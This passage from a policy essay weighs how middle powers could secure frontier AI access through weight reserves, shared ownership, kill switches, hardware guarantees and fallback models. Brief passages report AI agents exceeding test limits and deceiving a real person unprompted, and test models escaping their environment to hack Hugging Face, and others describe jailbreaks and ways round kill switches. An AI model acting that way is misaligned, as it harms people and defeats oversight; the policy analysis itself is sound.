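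- **Updates.** Developers deposit each new model within 30 days of selling it. A missed deposit counts as a breach and triggers compensation, so members get a warning before they lose access.

Suppose that a country of ten million people uses as much AI as 20,000 advanced chips can provide, all of it from American companies. Essential services such as hospitals, payments and network defence account for 3,000 of those chips. The reserve has 8,000 chips and a model that was the best available on 1 January. On 1 March, during a quarrel over tariffs, the US government orders the companies to stop serving the country, and it lifts the order on 1 September.

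The essential services stop on 1 March, and the keyholders release the model the next day. Hospitals that have rehearsed the switch every few months are working again by the end of the week. The tax office, which never rehearsed, needs six weeks to adapt its software. Work that would fill the other 17,000 chips has to wait unless the country can rent computing power elsewhere.

The deposited model is useful for a shorter time than the chips. If the frontier advances one index point a month and open-weight models trail it by four months, as assumed earlier, the best open-weight model catches up with the reserve's copy by 1 May, and the reserve should switch to it then. On 1 September the copy is eight points behind the frontier and the open-weight model is four behind. If open-weight models trailed by nine months, the copy would stay ahead of them throughout the cut-off. Under either assumption,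 the chips stay useful until the last day. Network defence suffers most from the gap with the frontier, because some attackers have newer models.

Running 3,000 chips for six months takes about 13 million chip-hours, which would cost around $40 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The standing cost is a bigger obstacle, because 8,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each, installed, would cost $400 million, and replacing them every four years would cost $100 million a year. Two years of replacement costs would exceed the uranium bank's entire budget. The reserve could recover some of this money by renting out its chips, on condition that it can reclaim them within a day.

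To defeat the reserve, the supplier state would have to pressure both hosts or stop the deposits. Either move would be visible, and the copy already in the reserve would still work. But the supplier could refuse to license replacement chips, which would make the reserve obsolete after a few years. The reserve's size is also a limit, because three such countries losing access together would need 9,000 chips for essential services alone. The greatest difficulty is getting the deposits, since a developer would have to trust foreign keyholders with its most valuable property and its government would have to accept the risk of theft. A reserve with only open-weight models would avoid that negotiation and, in this example, would serve almost as well after two months.

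### Shared ownership on the Intelsat model

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, let countries own part of the system they depended on. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) proposes it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

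The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because the likely alternative was a system owned by the telephone company AT&T that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data, and they could own the ground stations on their territory. COMSAT managed the system.

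Members had votes in proportion to their use, which was first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent. Members that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points, which required at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could then pass these decisions over European objections. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

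The United States had secured these favourable initial terms by promising to renegotiate them, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems. Intelsat's rules also forbade price discrimination, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, customers in poor countries paid less too. A state receiving AI access might want similar parity. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables eventually removed the rich members' incentive to maintain the arrangement, and they privatised Intelsat in 2001.

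If the United States had defected in the 1960s, the other members would have had their ground stations and technical data but couldn't have replaced a satellite, because the American government had a monopoly on launchers. They were protected because the network was useless to Americans without foreign ground stations. But a data centre in Texas can serve Texans without a foreign partner. Forethought's paper points out that the United States depends on allies for chips more than it ever did for satellites, but that this could change once it makes its own chips or owns enough of them. The paper leaves enforcement to future work, including whether members could hold a state to its commitments after it had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

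MacAskill addresses that problem in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal he describes as work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning non-members that agree not to train frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

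The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and whether a non-member is in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Standing matters most to a recipient, because countries in good standing may buy API access and the United States could not remove that status by itself. Prices and waiting times are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might control those.

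The requirement for founders' agreement matters because the United States could hold more than two thirds of the votes on its own. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other 77 points voted, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the requirement, so under that text the United States could in that case take even major decisions alone.

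MacAskill's proposal adds physical safeguards to the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The purpose, according to Forethought, is to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once it has AGI.

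If the host state defected under these terms, six of the other eight founders could still unlock the weights without American consent and run the model on their half of the machines. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and a state that controls the building where this happens may find a way to copy it. A kill switch works only if its signal gets through, so soldiers who seized a data centre would first cut its outside connections. Chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their use would be harder to defeat, and Belfield describes these as a future possibility. The American president would also have access to the kill switches for the data centres abroad and could use them against the allies.

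Members would have to ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. A country that joined would therefore give up much of its ability to develop frontier AI independently, and if the locks failed, it would be worse off than a customer that had kept its own programme.

The United States would give up the most control under this design, so it has the most reason to refuse. MacAskill thinks it might accept in exchange for shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips, or because allies threatened to withhold chipmaking machines. He argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happens. He thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve explosively, but when he wrote, he thought they probably would not.

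## Safety grounds for a cut-off and who would judge them

A treaty or shared institution of this kind would make access harder to withdraw. A supplier has a serious reason to resist that, because nobody knows everything a frontier model can do when its developer releases it. Users keep finding new abilities, and new ways around the safeguards, for months afterwards.

Some of those abilities are dangerous. In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant gains in multi-stage simulated attacks. Anthropic claims that its later Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In Fable 5, the public version, Anthropic restrains these abilities mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation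 and block dangerous requests.

Anthropic does not expect such safeguards to hold forever. In its statement of 12 June, it predicted that someone will probably find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. A supplier that had promised never to suspend access would then have to keep serving attackers until it had a fix. In June, the controls ended eighteen days after the order, though negotiation took up part of that time and Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

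A model may also do harm that no customer asked for. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests. The institute said it had never seen such severe deception of a real person, "unprompted, in the real world", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute had switched off some safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers might never see this behaviour. If they did, a recipient's good conduct would not justify leaving the model running.

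A supplier may also cut off access to prevent copying. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) recommends spreading weaker models widely but keeping the most advanced ones under "controlled, revocable access", because a rival could copy or distil anything available worldwide. This justifies blocking a customer who uses a model's answers to train another model, but not blocking that customer's whole country. Cutting off paying customers also won't recover weights that have already been stolen.

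The case for being able to withdraw access is therefore strong for a particular model in an emergency, but much weaker for all the AI a country uses. Providers can also take milder steps, such as closing one account, or blocking one kind of request from a model and sending it to an older one, as Anthropic now does with Fable 5.

### No equivalent of weapons-grade uranium

Nuclear suppliers could promise reactor fuel and still refuse bomb material, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. They can also estimate how long the country would need to make enough material for a weapon, known as its "breakout time", and schedule visits accordingly. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical trace. Inspectors at a data centre would find the same chips whether a customer had used them to design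 a vaccine or a pathogen.

Hatz and her co-author conclude that the Atoms for Peace bargain is hard to repeat without a counterpart to weapons-grade material, and that reliably verifying an advanced model's safety is currently very difficult. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the problem because, according to *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez, 2026), they share a model and differ only in a layer of settings that Anthropic applies when it runs. A power company checking its control software for flaws may type the same request as a criminal planning to attack it.

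Anthropic's filters are the nearest thing to an enrichment limit, but they work only where the provider controls the machines, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the filters. A supplier that wants to keep civilian and dangerous uses apart therefore has to keep the model on its own servers, where it can also cut off access. The filters also reduce customers' privacy, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around them.

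The nuclear distinction was less clear in practice than on paper. A reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how nuclear trade sped up the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel. But suppliers could at least write a numerical limit into a contract and send someone to check it.

Scholars disagree about whether the nuclear comparison is worth making. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the comparison puts too much weight on weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows what not to copy. She also reports that, to restore a line that can be checked, some researchers would make civilian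 and military systems technically easier to tell apart, and others would monitor chips, which are easier to verify than software. Counting chips could show how much computing power a country has, but not whether a model's filter has a flaw.

### Commitments triggered by measured abilities

Hatz and her co-author would move the focus from hardware to what models can do. Their example is the "if-then commitment", which Holden Karnofsky describes in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A developer or government promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. In the version Hatz and her co-author examine, development continues unless an evaluation reaches a trigger the parties agreed in advance.

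An access guarantee could take the same form. The supplier would keep a model available unless tests showed that, even with its safeguards on, the model gave users a dangerous ability named in the agreement. The supplier would restore access once the repaired model passed the same tests.

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a framework for scoring jailbreaks, which could serve as the trigger for a cut-off. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or saves them a lot of skill, time or money.

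Amazon's finding would probably have fallen short of the rule's standard. The technique was easy, essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. But by Anthropic's account, much weaker models could do the same, so the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. Officials might reasonably distrust a rule that Anthropic helped to write after the dispute and that decides it in Anthropic's favor, but they could check Anthropic's claim by giving the weaker models the same task.

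The case for this kind of suspension also weakens with time. Anthropic gives the example of a software flaw whose discovery would have greatly helped an attacker before it was publicly disclosed, but would no longer do so because ordinary scanners can find it. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to nine months, as assumed earlier, a suspension based on a model's unique abilities should rarely need to last longer than that.

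American export law already contains triggers that a company can calculate. The chip rule of November 2026 applies to data centres above a published amount of computing power, and National Law Review notes that the public had 60 days to comment, though the rule had already taken effect. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to use the rule's 90-day transition period to check their existing customers. By contrast, the June letter, as quoted by Harvard Law Review, imposed a licence requirement on two models by name. Another developer could not tell from the letter which abilities would make its own model subject to a licence.

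However, a model's hacking skill is harder to measure than computing power. A tester who gets no dangerous answer may have prompted the model badly. Hatz and her co-author also warn that competition makes it hard for a leading state or developer to commit credibly to putting safety first. If the developer ran its own tests, the commitment would depend on self-reporting, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the convention had no formal inspections and that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

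### Telling a recall from pressure

Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) warns that nobody can rely on a model if officials need too little evidence to suspend it, and that a dangerous model stays available too long if they need too much. Outsiders can't observe an official's motives, but they can observe how a suspension works, and five features help them tell a safety recall from political pressure.

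The treatment of domestic users is probably the most telling sign of whether a cut-off is really about safety. A model that helps people attack power grids is as dangerous in domestic hands as in foreign ones, so a recall should normally cover both. The June order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost the models only as a side effect. A defender of the order could answer that the government feared foreign intelligence services in particular, but an American criminal could have used the weakness Amazon found just as well.

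A supplier with good evidence can usually show it to someone outside the dispute, even if it can't publish it. Days after the order, Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Amazon knew its own findings, and CAISI tested the repair, but CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. No public account describes an independent laboratory or an allied government reviewing the evidence, although Britain's institute was well placed to review it because it had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release.

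The strongest evidence in the government's favour is that the order left customers a replacement, since all of Anthropic's older models kept working in June. A government that wants to hurt its customers has little reason to leave them a good substitute.

The letter applied "until further notice". An expiry date would have forced officials to restate their reasons or let the order lapse. The controls ended sooner than they might have under a typical fixed term, but a hospital deciding on 13 June whether to rewrite its software could not have known they would.

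Demands unrelated to safety would suggest that the cut-off was a form of pressure, and the evidence is mixed. Washington is not known to have asked foreign governments for anything. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", which fits a recall. But officials also wanted a full account of who had received Mythos. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that Lutnick also said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", which is an aim of industrial policy. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation was still in force when the order came. No known demand in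 June concerned that designation.

A government could satisfy all five tests and still use a cut-off to pressure other states. It might suspend a model for everyone for 30 days, leave the older one running, and renew the suspension throughout a round of trade talks without mentioning trade. The tests would work better if the supplier accepted them as duties beforehand and someone else judged whether it had met them.

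### Who should decide

The ratings below are rough estimates.

| Judge | Speed | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier state | Hours | Strongest, since the evidence stays in its own agencies | Low among recipients |
| A joint panel of supplier and recipient experts | Days, if it already exists | Adequate with vetted members | Moderate on both sides |
| National AI security institutes | Days for a model they know, weeks for a new one | Good between close allies | Fairly high, if developers give them access |
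| An international body | Weeks or months | Weakest, since staff come from many states | Potentially the widest |

In an emergency, only the supplier state or the developer can act fast enough. But even an honest supplier will suspend access too readily, because foreigners bear much of the loss. Suppose each day of suspension causes losses of 5 to foreign users and 1 to the supplier's own side, and prevents harm of 100 if the danger is real. Given the total losses, the supplier should suspend access if it thinks the danger is at least 6 per cent likely, but it will do so at 1 per cent if it counts only its own side's losses.

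National institutes have the technical skill to correct such a decision, but they depend on developers for access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports, citing the Financial Times, that a year later the company declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, although similar American organisations had access. Without access to a model, evaluators can only assess documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in Norway while both models were switched off, assessed the transparency of Anthropic's safety report and did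 not evaluate the models. An institute expected to judge a suspension therefore needs a right of access that begins before the dispute.

Belfield and others have proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Hatz's review lists the usual objections: the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and states disagree about the risks. An agency would also have to examine hacking techniques that become dangerous if they leak. It would be better suited to writing the tests and triggers for a cut-off in advance, when a few months' delay does less harm.

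The supplier could suspend a model at once for seven days, after which access would resume unless a standing panel voted to extend the suspension. The panel might have two experts from the supplier's institute, two from recipients' institutes and a chair both sides accept. In June, the panel could have tested Amazon's technique on weaker models within the week. If it had confirmed Anthropic's results, Fable 5 would have returned on 19 June instead of 1 July. If the government had stronger evidence, it would have had to show it to the panel's two vetted foreign experts or let the suspension lapse.

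American officials would dislike that default and might accept it only from close allies that offered something in return. Chicago Policy Review suggests that allies with better access should commit to common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers. Even then, the panel couldn't switch a model back on, because the developer would still obey its own government. But the panel's vote could decide whether the supplier owed the compensation it had promised.

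## What a recipient can hold to protect itself

If a supplier cuts off access, a ruling that it owes compensation won't keep a hospital's software running. To protect itself without relying on the supplier's word, a recipient needs assets it controls. Some of these reduce the harm a cut-off would do to the recipient (*D* in the earlier model), and others increase the harm to the supplier. The costs and times in the table are rough estimates.

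| What the recipient holds | Cost to the recipient | Time needed | Lowers the harm? | Raises the supplier's cost? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights in a secured local data centre | Hundreds of millions of dollars for essential services | One to two years | Yes, if it also holds the keys | Hardly | Developers resist; the copy ages |
| Chips that several states govern | Unknown | Several years of development | Yes | Yes, if each side has a veto | One broken device could leak the model |
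| An American company's data centre on its grid | Land, cheap power, quick permits | One to two years | No | Yes | The company bears the loss, but its government gives the order |
| A chokepoint in the chip supply chain | Lost exports and retaliation | None, for states that have one | No | Yes | Escalation |
| A weaker model it can run itself | Chips and regular rehearsals | Months | Yes | No | Too weak for some uses |
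| A frontier model built with other states | A share of about $500 billion | Two years or more | Yes, if it succeeds | Hardly | Needs American chips to begin |

### Weights at home or in escrow

A developer could install an encrypted copy of its model in a guarded data centre in the recipient's country. How useful the copy is in a cut-off depends on who holds the decryption keys. If the keys stay abroad, the developer can stop the model almost as easily as it can close an account. If the recipient holds them, the model keeps running and nobody abroad sees what the recipient asks it. In escrow, a third party keeps the copy or the keys and releases them after an agreed event, as the keyholders would in the shared reserve described earlier.

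Most middle powers can afford the building and chips. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that three million advanced chips in reasonably secure data centres would cost $275 to $300 billion, or up to $100,000 each. At that price, the 3,000 chips that ran essential services for a country of ten million in the earlier example would cost at most $300 million. This is twice the price used in that example, partly because Leicht adds a premium for inexperienced builders.

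Getting the developer's consent is much harder, because a thief needs to succeed only once and nobody can recall stolen weights. Leicht points out that many countries outside the United States haven't started thinking about how to secure their data centres. American officials also worried about theft when they wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required some data centres abroad to keep weights behind a narrow interface that even a rogue employee with physical access couldn't get around, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

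Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse. They recover their research costs in the months before competitors catch up, and a leaked copy would end that period at once. A recipient with the keys could also remove the model's filters or keep running a version with a known weakness during a dispute.

A developer might agree to deposit an older model, since a leak would harm the developer less. But the deposit would also be less useful to the recipient, because open-weight models will soon match an older model.

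### Chips that several states govern

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would let a recipient run a model without being able to read its weights. In their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The developer encrypts the model so that only particular devices can run it. The recipient can use the model in private but can't copy it, retrain it or remove its filters, and a device erases its secrets if someone tries to open it. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access".

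Whether access is irrevocable depends on how the parties configure the devices. The second processor accepts new rules only if the required parties sign them, and those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. The designers also suggest that a device might stop working unless it installs an update every three months or so. If each update needed the supplier state's signature, the supplier could end access within about three months by refusing to sign.

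A recipient should therefore ask for what the proposal calls an irrevocably allowed workload, a particular model with particular filters that the device will run even after its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues warn that this is risky because people may still be discovering what a model can do long after its release. Suppliers would lose the ability to recall the model in an emergency, which they have good reason to want.

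The devices might also help a recipient get later models, which a stored copy cannot provide. In principle, they could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with agreed states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this would be hard without a trusted third party acting as an escrow agent. They think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps in return for a market price.

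Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to renew the licences for it. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but think it would help states that are behind in AI to negotiate for slower development or shared technology. A supplier that cut off access would risk having much of its own computing power disabled in return. But the United States would first have to put its own data centres under a foreign veto, and could later escape it by making chips that don't need licences. That would be slow, because no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

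Sabotage in the factory is a problem for the whole scheme. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 bad devices, the examiners would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. But extracting a model may take only one bad device, and the chance of picking that one is 0.1 per cent. Allocating devices at random would at least stop the saboteur from choosing who receives the bad one.

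Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for a device that works only while the two processors agree. This protects against a hidden back door in either processor, but it doesn't protect continued access, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

No recipient can buy such a system yet. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that developing it could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on security. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider retrofitting existing chips or changing only their firmware or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classified 20 mechanisms by feasibility and placed those most needed for treaties, including hardware off-switches, at the research stage. It names flexHEG as one of four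 priorities for investment. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want a publicly backed programme to develop the technology.

The tools available sooner offer a recipient much less protection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers export documents, on-site inspections and location checks, which help a supplier monitor its chips but don't help a recipient keep a model. Some commercial chips already encrypt data while processing it, but Aarne and Petrie expect existing designs to have important security limitations when used for agreements between states.

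### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's main proposal, made in an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, is that a country should help American AI companies build the data centres they already want. In return, it would ask for frontier models "at least at parity with the US commercial market", so any model that went on sale to American businesses would go on sale in the host country too.

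*Beware the Permanent Periphery*, by Leicht, describes a deal in which the American company would build and own the data centre and, he hopes, pay for it. The host would contribute sites, electricity or political tolerance, and sometimes money. The host would have to move quickly, because companies can also build at home. Leicht considers 18 to 24 months a realistic benchmark for a big data centre and thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal.

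The host's threat to cut off the power if the company breaks its promise works only when the data centre is large. Leicht puts the planned computing capacity of one major American developer at roughly five to six gigawatts, so a host with one gigawatt would control up to a fifth of it. At the prices he uses, the equipment left without power would be worth around $50 billion, or somewhat less if an experienced company had built it. A host with a tenth of a gigawatt would control about 2 per cent of the developer's capacity, which the developer could probably replace elsewhere.

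Leicht prefers agreements with companies to agreements with Washington, because the American government tends to bring in unrelated disputes, as it did when it suspended its technology deal with Britain. A company with data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the countries that host them. Such lobbying might win allies an exemption in a commercial dispute, but it is weaker protection in an emergency. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to resist the June order and still switched off both models within hours.

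The parity clause also covers less than it seems to. On 19 June, while nobody could use Fable 5, Leicht said the suspension was compatible with parity because Americans had lost access too. A week later, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did, but his clause wouldn't have covered that either, because Mythos 5 was never on the ordinary market. For such models, he thinks allies would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on their companies' ties to China.

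As of June 2026, Leicht knew of no deal with an access guarantee of this kind. He thinks the United Arab Emirates was in a weak position to ask for one, because getting permission to import the chips was already difficult. A data-centre project in Norway had the beginnings of such an exchange, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over.

### Chokepoints and the risk of escalation

Some middle powers control things that American AI companies can't do without. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Leicht proposes using these as a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to a group of allies, those allies would restrict lithography machines, raw materials and, if the Asian producers joined, memory.

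He devised the shield to protect a joint frontier project, and gives two reasons why it might work better than the usual idea of using ASML as a weapon. The allies would act together, and they would threaten Nvidia as well as the American government. Nvidia needs these supplies to stay in business and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. The demand would be modest, since the allies would ask only that Washington keep allowing chip sales to the project.

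A memory embargo would take effect sooner than a ban on new lithography machines. Every new AI chip needs memory, so an embargo would slow Nvidia's production once its stocks ran out. A lithography ban would mainly limit future factories, and it would first hurt Taiwan, where Nvidia has its best chips made. Both measures would put pressure on Washington more slowly than an API cut-off would hurt a hospital that relies on the model.

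The United States could retaliate in other areas. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and says no clever AI policy can remove this danger. Japan, South Korea and Britain have the most to lose because they depend on American security guarantees, so he doubts they would reliably join. The shield would also use up bargaining power that its members might need for something else.

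A threat to retaliate must also be credible. After a cut-off, retaliating makes sense mainly if it might restore access. In the earlier model, with *V* at 10 and *D* at 20, regaining access would make the recipient better off by 30. A memory embargo with a one-in-four chance of restoring access would be worth 7.5, and the recipient should not impose one if it expected American countermeasures to do more harm than that. With a fallback that reduced *D* to 5, the embargo would be worth only 3.75. A recipient that prepares well for a cut-off therefore has less reason to carry out its threat, unless it also wants to deter future cut-offs.

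Middle powers could make their help to the United States conditional on continued access to frontier AI. The United States wants their chips, diplomatic support and military cooperation in its competition with China. In return, they could insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable models for their armed forces. This would work best early, while the United States still needs the help.

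Countries that use their supplies to the American chip industry to bargain for guaranteed access need an alternative if Washington refuses. The obvious one is to cut off those supplies and turn to China for models, but few governments that rely on American troops could threaten this convincingly. China could also withdraw access to its closed models, so a country that switched would still depend on a foreign supplier.

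### Weaker models as a fallback

A recipient can prepare for a cut-off much more cheaply with a weaker model that it runs itself. It can download an open-weight model or buy one from a developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral. The model itself need not cost much. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) gives prices per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) of $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both. Most of the expense is in reserving chips and testing the switch until it works.

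Leicht thinks such "fast followers", which stay some months behind the frontier, don't solve the problem. If Washington tightly restricts the best models, followers can no longer study or distil them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, a country is better off importing the best models. He adds in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in a direct contest, such as network defence or financial trading, no model is good enough if the opponent has a better one.

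That argument is convincing for a permanent loss of the frontier, but it leaves out temporary cut-offs. The June suspension lasted 19 days. A hospital that can schedule operations with last year's model for three weeks avoids most of the harm, even if relying on that model for three years would put it at a disadvantage. In the earlier calculation, lowering *D* from 20 to 5 doubled the cut-off risk that a recipient could accept. Leicht himself wants governments to encourage fast followers where ordinary economic policy can do so, because they slightly reduce American leverage and suit work that doesn't need the frontier.

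He doubts that Washington would welcome an allied open-weight model, even as an alternative to Chinese ones. If it stayed four months behind the frontier, he told 80,000 Hours, American defenders would have only four months to prepare for each dangerous ability before everyone had it, and American developers would have only that long to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

A recipient can now run Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, where Beijing can't switch them off. It still has to trust how the developers trained them, which matters most in security work. Future supply is uncertain. Leicht wrote in mid-2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be abandoning open release, though SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi had published a new family of open models.

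### A frontier model of their own

The most expensive protection is a frontier model that middle powers build together. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, but warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

| Item | Estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters' support, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
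| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power for the period before the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the likeliest founders. Together they have about 520 million people, so the project would cost roughly $240 per person a year. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch. That would probably be very fast for a multinational project, since Eurodif's enrichment plant took about ten years from decision to full output.

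The project would at first increase its members' dependence on the United States. It would need about three million American-designed chips. The United States already controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The project's engineers would also need American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) until they had built their own. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

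The United States could also offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving the group. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they couldn't take back.

His support for the idea is conditional. In February 2026, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In May, a month after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Leicht was still confident that middle powers couldn't solve the problem by building frontier systems themselves. Days after the June order, he wrote that sceptics like him had dismissed that option too readily. He argued that if frontier models determine which countries are powerful, and the United States is as unreliable as it looked, only a frontier model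 of their own would make middle powers independent.

But Leicht predicts in the same essay that no government will pay for the project, and he returns to access deals as the realistic course. So the June order changed his view of what the worst case would require much more than it changed his recommendations. Reed (2026) interviewed Leicht a week after the order and reports that Leicht expects the project's cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore cost about $600 billion.

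guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises the essay but objects that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The objection is fair if governments take the $500 billion as the price of any protection at all. A fallback for essential services would cost less than a thousandth of that and would cover the kind of cut-off that has actually happened.

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give a different reason for building jointly: a country with guaranteed access still has no say in how developers train and oversee their models, or how fast they proceed. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A foreign customer could not have prevented this, even with a perfect access guarantee.

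One proposal is for mid-sized economies to pool their resources and train a model across data centres in several countries, so that no single site needs enough power for the whole job. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody has shown the newest techniques for distributed training to work at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. They also accept that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

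Even a successful partnership would give its members a say only over their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep training theirs, perhaps faster with another competitor, and an accident could still affect Europe. To influence American training, middle powers would need bargaining power over American companies. They could use a data-centre deal or a chokepoint to demand a role in testing as well as access. They would need to make that role binding too, or a developer could withhold its next model from the testers, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute.

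## Whether guaranteed access would ease a rival's fear

Allies worry mainly about losing American models they rely on. China has less to lose from a cutoff, because its own developers trail the American ones by months and American AI companies don't sell to it. A rival government is more likely to fear the American lead itself. It may fear missing the economic gains from AI, becoming militarily inferior, being coerced, or being harmed by an accident in an American laboratory. Access to American models would help with the economic fear, but would do little about the others unless the United States gave up most of its lead.

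### Four fears

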